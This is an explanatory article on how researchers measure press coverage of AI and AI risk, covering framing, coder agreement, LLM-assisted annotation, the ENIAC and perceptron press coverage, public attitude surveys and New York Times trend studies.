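# How press coverage of machine intelligence shaped expectations of AI risk

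## What do researchers measure when they study press coverage of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work associated with human thought, such as translating, playing chess or writing software. The press has covered thinking machines since 1946, when the public first heard about electronic computers, about a decade before the field got its name. Three claims recur in that coverage: that computing power, memory, chips or electricity will determine when machine intelligence arrives; that machines will soon put many people out of work; and that people will lose control of what they have built. For decades, this coverage was most readers' only contact with the technology. Communication scholars, and more recently computer scientists, have tried to measure what it contained.

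Researchers use "AI risk" variously to cover lost jobs, everyday harms (biased decisions, invasions of privacy, fraud and malfunctions), human extinction, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A researcher who reports "more coverage of risk" may have found more coverage of any one of these.

Researchers also distinguish the popular press (newspapers and magazines for general readers) from the trade press (journals for people in one industry or occupation, including the managers who buy technology). Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, reviewed earlier studies and found that the great majority used only American or British sources, and that the New York Times dominated several of the most comprehensive ones.

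### Frames, topics and tone

A frame is a way of presenting a subject that selects some aspects of it. In the standard definition, from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), frames define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a text need not do all four. Entman's example was American foreign news during the cold war, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

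Two reporters can likewise cover a warehouse that installs robots in different ways without either getting a fact wrong. One writes about productivity and treats slow adoption as the problem, while the other writes about the packers, holds the employer responsible and presents retraining as the remedy.

A frame is the way a writer presents a topic. A writer can frame AI in hospitals, for example, as a rescue for tired doctors or as a threat to patients' privacy. In *News framing*, de Vreese (2005) calls frames generic if they appear across many subjects, as conflict and economic consequences do. Issue-specific frames, such as "killer robots" for AI, belong to one subject. They capture more detail, but scholars tend to invent a new set for every study, so the results can't be combined.

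Tone is a coarser measure than framing. Coders or software score whether a text presents AI favourably, unfavourably or neutrally. Entman criticised coders who add up positive and negative messages as if they carried equal weight, so that a headline counts the same as a remark in the twentieth paragraph. Tone and frame also don't always match. For example, a cheerful business article about savings on staff is favourable to AI but is also about lost jobs.

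### How a content analysis works

In content analysis, people or software systematically sort a defined sample of texts into categories so that researchers can count the results. A typical example is Chuan, Tsai and Cho's *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), which covered five American dailies from January 2009 to mid-September 2018. A search of two news databases for the phrase "artificial intelligence" returned 2,485 articles, of which 1,475 came from the New York Times and 14 from the New York Post. The researchers then drew a random sample of 399 in proportion to each newspaper's share of these articles, so their results for "American newspapers" lean heavily on the New York Times.

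The choice of outlets can strongly affect what a study finds. Ryazanov and colleagues took 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, which included the Daily Mail and the Times of India but excluded the New York Times because it charges readers. For *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched more than seven million articles from 325 sources, but their database lacked the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. Three services that distribute companies' press releases (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) supplied about 43% of the articles that mentioned AI, so a large part of the coverage they measured was companies describing themselves.

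Searching for "artificial intelligence" misses articles about "electronic brains" or "automation", and is useless for 1946, when nobody used the phrase. It also returns irrelevant articles. Ryazanov and colleagues had to discard 4,525 in which AI appeared only outside the body of the text.

Researchers also choose a unit of analysis, the piece of text that gets a label. Chuan and colleagues labelled whole articles. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz labelled paragraphs in their study of thirty years of the New York Times, Ryazanov and colleagues labelled sentences, and others have labelled only headlines. The choice changes the percentages. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, 99 of the 399 articles discussed both risks and benefits, and each counts once as mixed. If paragraphs were labelled instead, one of those articles might count as three hopeful paragraphs and two worried ones.

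The codebook contains written definitions of each category and rules for borderline cases. Chuan and colleagues' list of risks included lost jobs, bias, privacy, a "runaway train" and a threat to human existence. Coders apply the codebook to the articles, and the researchers count the results. In this study, 190 articles, or 47.6%, mentioned at least one risk. But one of the most common "risks" was the technology's shortcomings, meaning that AI did not work well enough, so 47.6% greatly overstates the share of articles warning about dangerous machines.

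### Do the coders agree?

Researchers have several people label the same texts independently and report coder agreement, which is how often the coders give a text the same label, usually corrected for chance. With only one coder, nobody could tell whether the totals reflect what the newspapers printed or that coder's own judgment.

Suppose that two coders, A and B, mark 100 headlines as alarming or not alarming, with these invented results:

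| | B: alarming | B: not alarming | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: alarming | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: not alarming | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| B's total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They give the same label to 10 + 75 = 85 headlines, so raw agreement is 0.85. Much of that comes cheap, because both coders say "not alarming" most of the time. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains chance agreement by imagining that each coder tosses a weighted coin instead of reading. A's coin gives "alarming" 20% of the time and B's 15%. Both coins would give "alarming" for 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 of the headlines and "not alarming" for 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, so the coders would agree on 0.71 of them without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders filled:

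kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low figure here reflects real disagreement, since both coders picked only 10 of the 25 headlines that at least one of them found alarming. If the headlines had been more evenly divided, with 45 that both called alarming and 40 that neither did, the same raw agreement of 0.85 would have given a kappa of 0.70.

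This matters most for rare categories, and extinction is rare in most samples of AI news. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found the same pattern in real data when they recoded texts from 14 political science studies. In four of those studies the category of interest was rare, and raw agreement exceeded 85% while Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, stayed below 0.45.

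The minimum acceptable score for agreement between coders is a matter of convention. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, list cut-offs from a lenient 0.4 to a strict 0.8, with 0.67 as a common compromise. The choice of agreement measure also matters. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend alpha, partly because it works with any number of coders and with missing labels. They fault kappa because it can reward two coders for using the categories at different rates.

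They also reject the index that Chuan and colleagues used, a formula by Perreault and Leigh that corrects for chance agreement using only the number of categories, and so overstates agreement when some categories are rare. On the invented headlines it gives 0.84, while kappa is 0.48. The average of 0.8 that Chuan and colleagues report, from 40 articles, is therefore weaker evidence that their coders agreed than it appears, especially for the rarest risks.

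Low agreement between coders is often a sign that the codebook is vague. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, agreement among the same three people coding the same texts rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. But Baden and colleagues argue that some texts support two readings. A headline like "Robots to take over the dull jobs", for example, could be a promise or a threat. Researchers who tighten the rules until everyone agrees may gain reliability (repeated coding gives the same answer) but lose validity (the answer captures what they set out to measure).

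### When software does the coding

Human coders are slow and expensive, and they can read their own expectations into a text. Software can code far more text, but it introduces errors of its own.

A dictionary method counts an article as using a frame if it contains words from a list. Imbrie and colleagues detected a "World Without Work" frame by searching for phrases such as "mass joblessness", or for "replace" close to "job". The method is transparent and anyone can repeat it, but it doesn't account for what the words mean in context. The researchers had to drop "terminator" from the "Killer Robots" list because it produced too many false hits. They kept "existential risk" on that list, so an article about losing control of a civilian system could count as one about weapons.

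It is hard to tell how many articles a search for frames has missed. Imbrie and colleagues found one of their four frames in 3,207 of 125,567 articles on AI. When they checked 250 articles by hand, they judged that the search had missed six. At that rate, it would have missed about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 articles with no detected frame, nearly as many as it found. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 250 articles, but it is reason enough to distrust the finding that more than 95% of the coverage had no identifiable frame.

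Topic models need no word list. They group words that tend to occur together, and the researcher names each group. This works well for discovering what a large archive is about but badly for identifying frames, because an article about software that catches tumours and one about software that misses them share most of their vocabulary. Ryazanov and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier study whose "frames" were subjects such as "AI & Healthcare". Supervised classifiers instead learn from examples that people have already coded, so they also learn any mistakes those people made.

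In the newest approach, researchers give the codebook to a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have it label the texts. The evidence on how well this works is conflicting. Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models with three human coders. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, agreement among the humans averaged 0.61, and agreement between humans and models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 for every model but the oldest. The texts that were hard for people to label were also hard for the models. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found instead that human coders consistently outperformed language models at analysing frames in American news about the 2022 mpox outbreak.

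Part of the gap probably comes from differences in the human coding. Nakamura and colleagues' coders had no training on the tasks and could not discuss hard cases, so the models had an easier standard to meet. Kunjar and colleagues used a codebook they had refined while reading the coverage. Nakamura and colleagues also used newer models.

A model's labels can agree well with human labels on individual texts and still lead to a wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks, then ran typical social science statistical tests on the labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and classifying frames was among the riskiest tasks. The 31% figure is dated because stronger models have appeared, and it treats human labels as the truth, which Nakamura and colleagues dispute.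 The paper's more durable warning is that, by picking among models and rewordings of the instructions, researchers could produce a "significant" result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Published studies should therefore report which models and instructions the researchers tried, and how the labels compare with a hand-coded sample.

### Content, effect and accuracy

Claims about press coverage of AI may concern its content (what outlets printed), its effect (what readers came to believe) or its accuracy (whether events matched the coverage). Content analysis measures only content, but writers in this field often use it to draw conclusions about effect and accuracy. Chuan and colleagues state that they assume no causal link between coverage and opinion, but write in their conclusion that news media "influence people's attitudes towards an emerging technology". Imbrie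 and colleagues call frames "a barometer of public perceptions", though they did not survey anyone.

Researchers cannot infer the effect of coverage from its content alone, for several reasons. An archive holds what a newspaper published, but most readers skip most of it. Readers also bring their own beliefs to an article, which is why Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience. Public opinion can also shape coverage, when editors commission stories about what already worries their readers. A single event can also affect both coverage and public opinion. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the sites that Ryazanov and colleagues followed went from publishing an average of 132 articles on AI a month to 842. Millions of people tried the chatbot in the same months, so a shift in the polls could have come from the articles, the chatbot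 or both.

A framing effect is a change in a reader's judgement caused by how a subject is presented, with the facts held constant. Entman describes a well-known experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when the same option was described as leaving 400 to die. Journalists, however, seldom reword identical facts. Kunjar and colleagues explain that news frames mostly work by emphasis, so a story about lost jobs and one about productivity give readers different information. People in an experiment also read what the experimenter gives them. To show that AI coverage has an effect, researchers have to assign AI stories to readers at random, as some have done, or follow the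 same people's reading and beliefs over time.

Measuring accuracy requires different evidence from measuring tone, because researchers have to compare dated forecasts with what happened. Ryazanov and colleagues' coding shows more talk of danger after ChatGPT's release, and they describe this coverage as more "alarmist". But that word implies that the warnings exaggerated the danger, which a count of sentences cannot establish. Many articles cannot be scored for accuracy because they give no date by which their predictions could be proved false, as when a reporter writes that AI "may one day" replace lawyers.

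## How did the press describe the first computers, and what did the public make of it?

On 14 February 1946, the United States War Department showed reporters ENIAC, a giant electronic calculator that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School had built in secret during the war. The best-known argument that journalists taught the public what to believe about thinking machines is based on this single press conference. The computer scientist C. Dianne Martin argued in *ENIAC* (1995) that the resulting headlines were a major influence on how people saw computers for decades.

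### The "wonder brain" of 1946

Reporters had plenty to write about. ENIAC weighed 30 tons and used more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. At the demonstration, the mathematician Arthur Burks had it add 5,000 numbers in one second, then calculate the path of a shell that takes 30 seconds to reach its target. The shell calculation took ENIAC 20 seconds, compared with about three days for a person. The hosts also wanted extensive coverage. Several leading scientists had dismissed the project as a waste of public money, and Martin describes the unveiling as a way to answer them and win funds for ENIAC's successor.

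The next day the Philadelphia Evening Bulletin called ENIAC a "30-Ton Electronic Brain" that "Thinks Faster than Einstein". Other newspapers called it a "Magic Brain", a "Man-Made 'Mental Giant'" and a "Lightning Robot Computer". They printed photographs of people looking small in a huge room of wires and switches. A few months later, Mechanix Illustrated laid a picture of ENIAC over a picture of a human brain.

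Martin gathered 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947. She analysed the nouns, adjectives and verbs their headlines used for the machine and its actions. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the recurring attributes were fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious. She reports no totals for these categories and no measure of agreement between coders, so her analysis shows that the press used the brain image but not how common it was.

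She does, however, print 36 of the headlines. Ten contain the word "brain", six contain "robot" and four mention Einstein. Allowing for overlaps, 18 of the 36 use at least one of the three. Most of the others are about speed, and some are sober, such as "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering" in the New York Times and "5000 Problems A Second Easy for Calculator" in the Washington Post. Several newspapers that used "brain" put the word in quotation marks, which suggests that their editors knew it was a figure of speech.

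Some of the headlines also mean less than Martin's lists imply. Under "characterization of ENIAC as a brain" she includes the Baltimore Sun's "Mechanical Mathematician 'Brain Child' of Hopkins Man", but "brain child" here means that ENIAC was the idea of John Mauchly, one of its two inventors. The only printed headline with the word "conscious" is "Hill Men Helped Make ENIAC Atom-Conscious", from the Los Alamos Times, a newspaper in the town built for the atomic bomb laboratory. It is a joke about ENIAC's first job, a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

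The same article contains the most ominous phrase in the collection, "a mathematical Frankenstein". In context, the phrase is praise for a machine that did in one step, without mistakes, what would take a human brain countless days. Nothing in the passage Martin quotes suggests that ENIAC might escape its makers. The press of 1946 had borrowed the vocabulary of science fiction, but in these headlines used it mainly to express awe.

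The source of the clippings also calls for caution. Martin found them among the court papers of a patent dispute between Sperry Rand and Honeywell over who had invented the electronic computer. They were in a file of personal papers belonging to Mauchly and John Atanasoff, a rival claimant. She assumed that they were representative of the national coverage. But people with a stake in the machine's reputation had kept these articles, and six of the 36 printed headlines come from Philadelphia newspapers, for which ENIAC was a local triumph. We cannot tell from this file what share of American newspapers called ENIAC a brain, or how many ignored it.

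### The engineers' corrections

The people who built and used the early machines objected almost at once, often in the same newspapers and sometimes in the same article. Under the headline "Army 'Robot Brain' Does 100 Years Math in 2 Hours", the New York Journal-American reported the War Department's warning that ENIAC did not replace original human thinking. The Baltimore Sun attributed the same point to Mauchly. When a school algebra student wrote to him that October, Mauchly replied that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic", and that a person must first decide which arithmetic to do.

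In Britain the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested ENIAC, described it in Nature in October 1946 as "an electronic calculating machine". The Times of London followed with an article headed "An Electronic Brain". Hartree wrote to complain, and a week later the newspaper printed his letter under the heading "A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought".

Martin concludes that his objections "fell on deaf ears". This is true of the headlines, but she coded only headlines, so her study cannot show what readers of the full articles learned. She defends this choice by arguing that many people read no further. That may be so, but a study of headlines will always make the press look more careless than a study of whole articles would.

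Government and industry also helped spread grand claims about computers, and the press was sometimes more cautious. In November 1946 Britain's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research announced a computer that the mathematician Alan Turing was designing, calling it "a New Automatic Brain" in the title of its press release. Fifteen years later the president of Remington Rand, which sold computers, told an industry conference that people said one top American physicist with a powerful computer could out-produce 1,000 Russian engineers. In 1965 *Time*'s *The Cybernated Generation* reported that most scientists now thought the early comparisons with the brain had gone too far, and quoted a Honeywell expert who put the computer "at about the level of an amoeba".

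### What the surveys asked, and what people answered

Martin cited attitude surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 as evidence that the headlines had an effect. She wrote that all of them found "a significant number" of people who still saw computers as "awesome thinking machines", but she gave no percentages.

Robert Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes for IBM, ran the 1963 survey. In May of that year, his interviewers asked a cross-section of 3,000 Americans whether they agreed with statements about computers, including that they "can think like a human being thinks", that "there is no limit to what these machines can do" and that "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening". Lee described the results in the industry magazine Datamation in December 1966 but gave no percentages.

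Lee found two separate attitudes towards computers. The dominant one was that the computer was a beneficial tool for business, science and the space programme. The other was unease about a machine that could think for itself. The two were independent, so a person's enthusiasm for computers did not predict whether they also found them disturbing. Newspapers carried many warnings about automation at the time, but Lee found that people were less troubled by the threat to jobs than by the idea of a machine that could do what only human minds had done.

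Lee's account supports Martin on one point. Few Americans had ever seen a computer, and Lee wrote that most of what they knew came from newspaper stories and television events such as election broadcasts. But instead of blaming journalists, he suspected that "we in the computer industry, in our enthusiasm" had helped to spread the belief that computers could solve any problem and never erred. Lee worked for IBM, so this admission is somewhat more credible because it reflected badly on his own industry, while his reassuring finding that most people welcomed computers is slightly less credible because it suited that industry.

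Time magazine and the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an umbrella body for computing associations, ran the 1971 survey. Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) gives two of its results and compares them with the magazine's own poll from about four years later. In 1971, 54% of adults agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 40% disagreed. About 92% thought that nobody could escape the influence of computers. A notice in the engineers' magazine Computer, *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), summarises a national survey that was probably the same one. The two results concern bureaucracy and daily life, and neither shows whether people thought that machines could think.

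Martin's 1981 figures come from Perry Morrison, who put Lee's questions to students at the University of New England in Australia. Students at one university are a poor guide to any national public, and an Australian sample is weak evidence of the effect of American headlines from 35 years earlier. Morrison's results also differed from Lee's. Noble and O'Connor, in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (1986), quote his finding that the largest cluster of answers expressed fear that computers would take jobs, dehumanise people, prove unreliable and gain power over their lives. These answers reflect anxiety about what organisations do with computers at least as much as awe at an electronic brain.

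The most useful survey for testing Martin's argument, which she did not use, was carried out in June 1971, when a Canadian polling firm questioned 1,030 people across the country for the federal government. *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (Social Survey Research Centre, 1972) gives the wording of the questions and the full results. The table shows some of these results beside the American figures.

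| Statement | Survey | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers can think the way humans can | Social Survey Research Centre, Canada, 1971 | 14% | 77% |
| There is almost no limit to what computers can do | Same | 53% | 30% |
| Computers can make some important decisions better than people | Same | 35% | 50% |
| People are going too far in using computers | Same | 43% | 38% |
| Computers make you think individuals are just becoming numbers | Same | 62% | 29% |
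| Computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number | AFIPS and Time, United States, 1971 | 54% | 40% |
| Computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number | Creative Computing, adults, about 1975 | 37% | 50% |

The sharp improvement in the computer's reputation that the last two rows appear to show may be an accident of who answered. The later poll covered only 300 adults, and the magazine that presented the results as an improvement was for computer enthusiasts, so it may have reached an unusually friendly group.

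### Did the headlines produce the attitudes?

In 1971 only a minority of Canadians thought of the computer as a thinking machine, which suggests that the headlines of 1946 had not fixed that idea in the public mind. When interviewers offered a choice of descriptions, 60% called the computer a very efficient mathematical machine, 19% just another appliance and 16% an intelligent machine. Only 7% of the whole sample thought it more intelligent than the average person.

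More than half, however, saw almost no limit to what computers could do. Martin lists "no limit" among the signs of belief in the awesome thinking machine, together with "can think like a human being". The Canadian answers show that these are different beliefs, since a person can expect computers to run the traffic, the hospitals and the tax office one day without believing that they think. By combining the two, Martin makes the myth look more widespread than it was, at least in Canada.

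Canadian opinion 25 years later may not reflect what Americans thought when ENIAC was announced. The image may have been stronger in the 1950s and then faded as computers became familiar. Martin has no survey from before the press conference or from the 17 years after it, so she cannot show that opinions changed when the headlines appeared. None of her surveys compared people who had read about ENIAC with people who had not.

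The wording of the questions is a further difficulty. Lee's questionnaire used the term "electronic brain machines", so a person who agreed with the statement may have been accepting the interviewer's phrase. Some of the statements that Martin reads as signs of a myth may instead measure enthusiasm. In 1984, Noble and O'Connor put a selection of Lee's statements to users of an Australian university library. People who agreed that computers "stagger your imagination" also tended to agree that computers would bring a better life and free people for more interesting work. Agreement with the "stagger" statement was much less closely linked to the distrustful answers.

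By the 1970s people also learned about computers from sources other than the press. In the Canadian sample, 72% had received something at home that a computer had printed, most often a bill, but only 13% reported direct contact with a computer. The complaint that individuals were becoming numbers probably came more from those bills, and from forms and account numbers, than from press stories about wonder brains. When the firm's analysts looked for groups of questions that people answered in similar ways, the group they labelled "Depersonalization/Loss of Control" explained the most variation, at 17.4%. Beliefs about a "supermachine" explained 4.5%. "Loss of control" here meant people losing control over their own lives, not operators being unable to switch off a machine.

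One of Lee's results does fit Martin's account. Among college-educated people without technical training, those who worked near computers or knew somebody who used them were less uneasy than those who did neither. Second-hand accounts may have caused the unease and experience dispelled it, or uneasy people may have avoided such work. A single survey cannot show which explanation is right.

Martin's claim that the press gave the public its first picture of a computer is very plausible, since readers had almost no other source. She also claims that exaggerated coverage produced enthusiasm, then disillusionment and distrust, and that the image it created may have slowed the acceptance of computers at work. These stronger claims lack evidence. For the disillusionment, she relies largely on the New York Times, which reported in 1971 that business users had become critical of their machines. But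 those users had years of experience with computers, which is enough to explain their disappointment without the press coverage.

### Did researchers build the myth too?

In an earlier version of her argument, from 1993, Martin contrasted journalists who exaggerated with computer scientists who tried to correct them. The media scholars Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore disagreed in *Imagining the thinking machine* (2017), which looked at magazines in which researchers themselves wrote for a wider audience. They took 1,240 articles from the index of the American monthly Scientific American and about 600 from the British weekly New Scientist between its first issue in 1956 and 1975. They then chose about 100 from each magazine for close reading.

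They use "myth" to mean a story that moves people to act, whether or not it is true. They describe three patterns in how writers built the story of the thinking machine.

Writers described what computers did in words borrowed from other fields, and the words kept their old meanings. In 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter suggested in Scientific American that the engineers of the great computing machines had copied their own brains without realising it. Five years later the mathematician John Kemeny wrote in the same magazine that he saw "no conclusive evidence for an essential gap between man and a machine". In 1971 New Scientist ran an item called "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling", about a robot with a sense of touch.

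Press reports also presented the failings of current computers as things they would later do well. In 1964, a New Scientist contributor expected a single computer to control traffic in the busier parts of cities within 20 years. A 1960 article offered hope of a cure for cancer because cancer could be defined as an error in a feedback system, which made it sound like a problem for computer scientists.

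The remaining pattern is controversy, which began well before the funding cuts of the 1970s that historians call the first AI winter. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and the power of Niagara to run it. Natale and Ballatore argue that such criticism helped to keep the myth alive, because disputes attract attention and press coverage. They compare AI with parapsychology, the study of supposed paranormal phenomena, which believers and sceptics both help to sustain.

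This is the weakest part of their study. If both praise and criticism feed the myth, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the idea. They did not measure whether disputed claims received more space or lasted longer than undisputed ones. They give no counts for any of the three patterns, and because they picked the articles most relevant to AI, they cannot say how often an ordinary reader of either magazine read about thinking machines.

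Their objection to Martin does not depend on counts, because a handful of signed articles by scientists is enough to refute the idea that only journalists made large claims. Polling of researchers also supports their objection. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* summarises a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. About equal numbers expected machines to match human intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years or later still. They were also split over whether an eventual "takeover" by AI was a negligible or a substantial risk. The poll is not directly comparable with the Canadian one, which asked the public about existing computers, but it shows that many specialists took the prospect of thinking machines seriously.

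Each study's choice of sources made it likely to blame the people it blamed. Martin examined headlines, which newspaper staff write, and Natale and Ballatore chose magazines partly because researchers wrote for them. The studies also concern different people. Mauchly and Hartree were explaining a calculator and had no reason to claim that it thought, whereas the scientists who came after them were trying to build a thinking machine.

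### The perceptron, 1958

The 1958 demonstration of the perceptron is a better test because its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, made his claims to reporters in person. Rosenblatt was a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, and the United States Navy held the demonstration in Washington on 7 July. A perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, learns to sort patterns by adjusting the strength of its internal connections as it is trained on examples. Reporters saw a simulation of one running on an ordinary IBM computer. After about fifty attempts, it learned to tell cards with squares marked on the left from cards with squares on the right.

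The New York Times printed a news agency's report the next day under the mild headline "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". But the report's first sentence said the Navy had revealed the embryo of a computer that it expected would be able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

Further down, the report attributes much of this to Rosenblatt. He said the perceptron would be the first device to think as the human brain does, and that perceptrons might one day explore the planets. He also said it would be possible "in principle" to build brains that could reproduce themselves on an assembly line and would be conscious of their existence. The two most startling claims in the opening sentence therefore came from the inventor, but either the Navy or the reporter turned what he had called possible in principle into something expected.

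Rosenblatt's own writing from that summer is hardly more restrained than the report, which mostly paraphrases him and may have made his claims sound stronger. In his laboratory's magazine, Research Trends, he announced the coming birth of a machine with human qualities that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". The New York Times quoted nearly the same words and credited them to the Navy.

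Four years later, in his book *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt blamed the press for some of scientists' hostility to his work. He compared the reporters of 1958 to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and cited an Oklahoma newspaper's headline about a Frankenstein monster. His complaint about that headline was fair, but the New York Times had taken its boldest claims from him and from the Navy, which funded the research, and had printed them without asking anyone else whether they were likely. A researcher who coded only headlines, as Martin did, would have filed the Times article under "learns" and missed its prediction of consciousness.

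## Has coverage of AI been mostly hopeful or mostly alarmed?

Researchers have collected memorable headlines from the 1940s and 1950s but have quantified little of the coverage. Several teams have used digital archives to measure the tone of AI coverage published since 1980. Until 2016, hopeful articles in the New York Times outnumbered gloomy ones by two or three to one. By 2021 that lead had shrunk or vanished in the large American dailies, and between 2022 and 2024 North American newspapers portrayed AI negatively somewhat more often than positively. English-language newspapers in China, India and the Middle East remained favourable. Much of the negative coverage expressed disappointment that AI did not work, rather than alarm.

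Many people who build AI, however, complain in private that the coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* quotes Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the coverage "sensationalised crap".

### Thirty years of the New York Times

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) started with every article the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left about 8,000. They hired three people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read each paragraph.

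The workers used five-point scales to rate how closely a paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked any that applied from a list of hopes and concerns, such as better healthcare, lost jobs or loss of control. Fast and Horvitz averaged the three ratings, discarded paragraphs with little to do with AI and grouped the rest by article. They called an article optimistic if its average was above 3, the midpoint of the scale, and pessimistic if below.

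Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years, even as the amount of coverage changed greatly. AI's share of the newspaper's articles fell after 1987, when a second AI winter began, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose sharply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz could not identify the cause of the rise, but it followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting.

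The labelling rules affect what "optimistic" means here. If two workers gave an article's only relevant paragraph a neutral 3 and the third gave it a 4, the average of 3.33 made the article optimistic. The researchers also counted enthusiasm about technical progress as optimism, so a report on an impressive breakthrough could count as optimistic even if some readers found the breakthrough unsettling.

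The workers' agreement was modest: they agreed on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic 70% of the time, before any correction for chance. If 70% of the labels were optimistic, two workers guessing in those proportions would agree 58% of the time, which gives a kappa of only about 0.29. Random mistakes are unlikely to have produced a lead of two or three to one, because they tend to make the two groups more equal in size, but a shared habit of reading any technical progress as good news could have.

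Although the balance stayed steady, what journalists hoped for and worried about changed. Complaints about AI's lack of progress peaked in 1988, when the newspaper reported that the industry was cutting back after failing to deliver machines that could recognise objects or reason like people. Those complaints then became rarer. Hopes for healthcare and education grew, as did worries about jobs and ethics. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s.

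For earlier decades, the newspaper's archive had only short summaries of articles. Between 1956 and 1986, 40 summaries mentioned AI, the first in 1977, and 247 mentioned robots, which in the 1950s mostly meant guided missiles. Fast and Horvitz judged these numbers too small to measure tone.

### How many warnings about loss of control?

Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of the three workers must tick a specific hope or concern before it counted as present in a paragraph. They tested the options on one concern, military uses of AI, by rereading every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked for it. They then calculated each option's precision, the share of counted paragraphs that really express the concern, and its recall, the share of paragraphs really expressing the concern that were counted.

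They accepted a single vote because many concerns were rare and a stricter rule would have lost too many real examples. With that rule, they found 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year. The table shows what the true number could be if the scores for military uses also applied to loss of control. The precision and recall columns are their measurements, and the other columns are illustrative.

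| Votes required | Precision | Recall | Mentions counted | Real | False | Real mentions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 231 | 187 | 44 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 110 | 110 | 0 | 77 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 34 | 34 | 0 | 153 |

The first row is based on about 187 real mentions (231 × 0.81). Requiring two votes would catch about 110 of them (187 × 0.59), and requiring three would catch about 34 (187 × 0.18). The same workers reading the same newspaper could have produced a total of 231, 110 or 34, depending on the rule.

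Recall is perfect in the first row only because the researchers reread just the paragraphs that at least one worker had ticked. They could not find warnings that all three workers had missed, and they acknowledge that true recall would be lower.

Precision may also have been lower for loss of control than for military uses. Most readers can recognise a killer drone, but loss of control is vaguer. The researchers' definition used the film Ex Machina and Skynet, the computer system in the Terminator films, as examples, so a worker could reasonably have ticked a film review. If only half of the 231 ticked mentions were real, the true number would be about 115.

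The upward trend is more trustworthy than the total. If workers wrongly ticked about the same share of AI articles every year, the errors would have raised the low figures of the 1980s proportionally more than the later ones, so the real increase would have been steeper than the reported one. The main weakness is the small number of mentions, since a few articles could change the percentage considerably in a year with little coverage.

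Fast and Horvitz also checked this trend on Reddit. They trained a classifier on the labelled newspaper paragraphs and ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". Its precision was 0.8 in a hand-checked sample of 100 posts. Talk of losing control of AI rose on Reddit much as it had in the newspaper, so the trend was probably not specific to one newspaper.

The Reddit check does not justify the phrase "public perception" in the paper's title. Reddit's users are not representative of the public, and they often discuss what they have read in the news. The researchers also did not measure the general balance of optimism and pessimism on Reddit, so the finding of two or three to one is based only on the New York Times.

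### The same decades, measured by software

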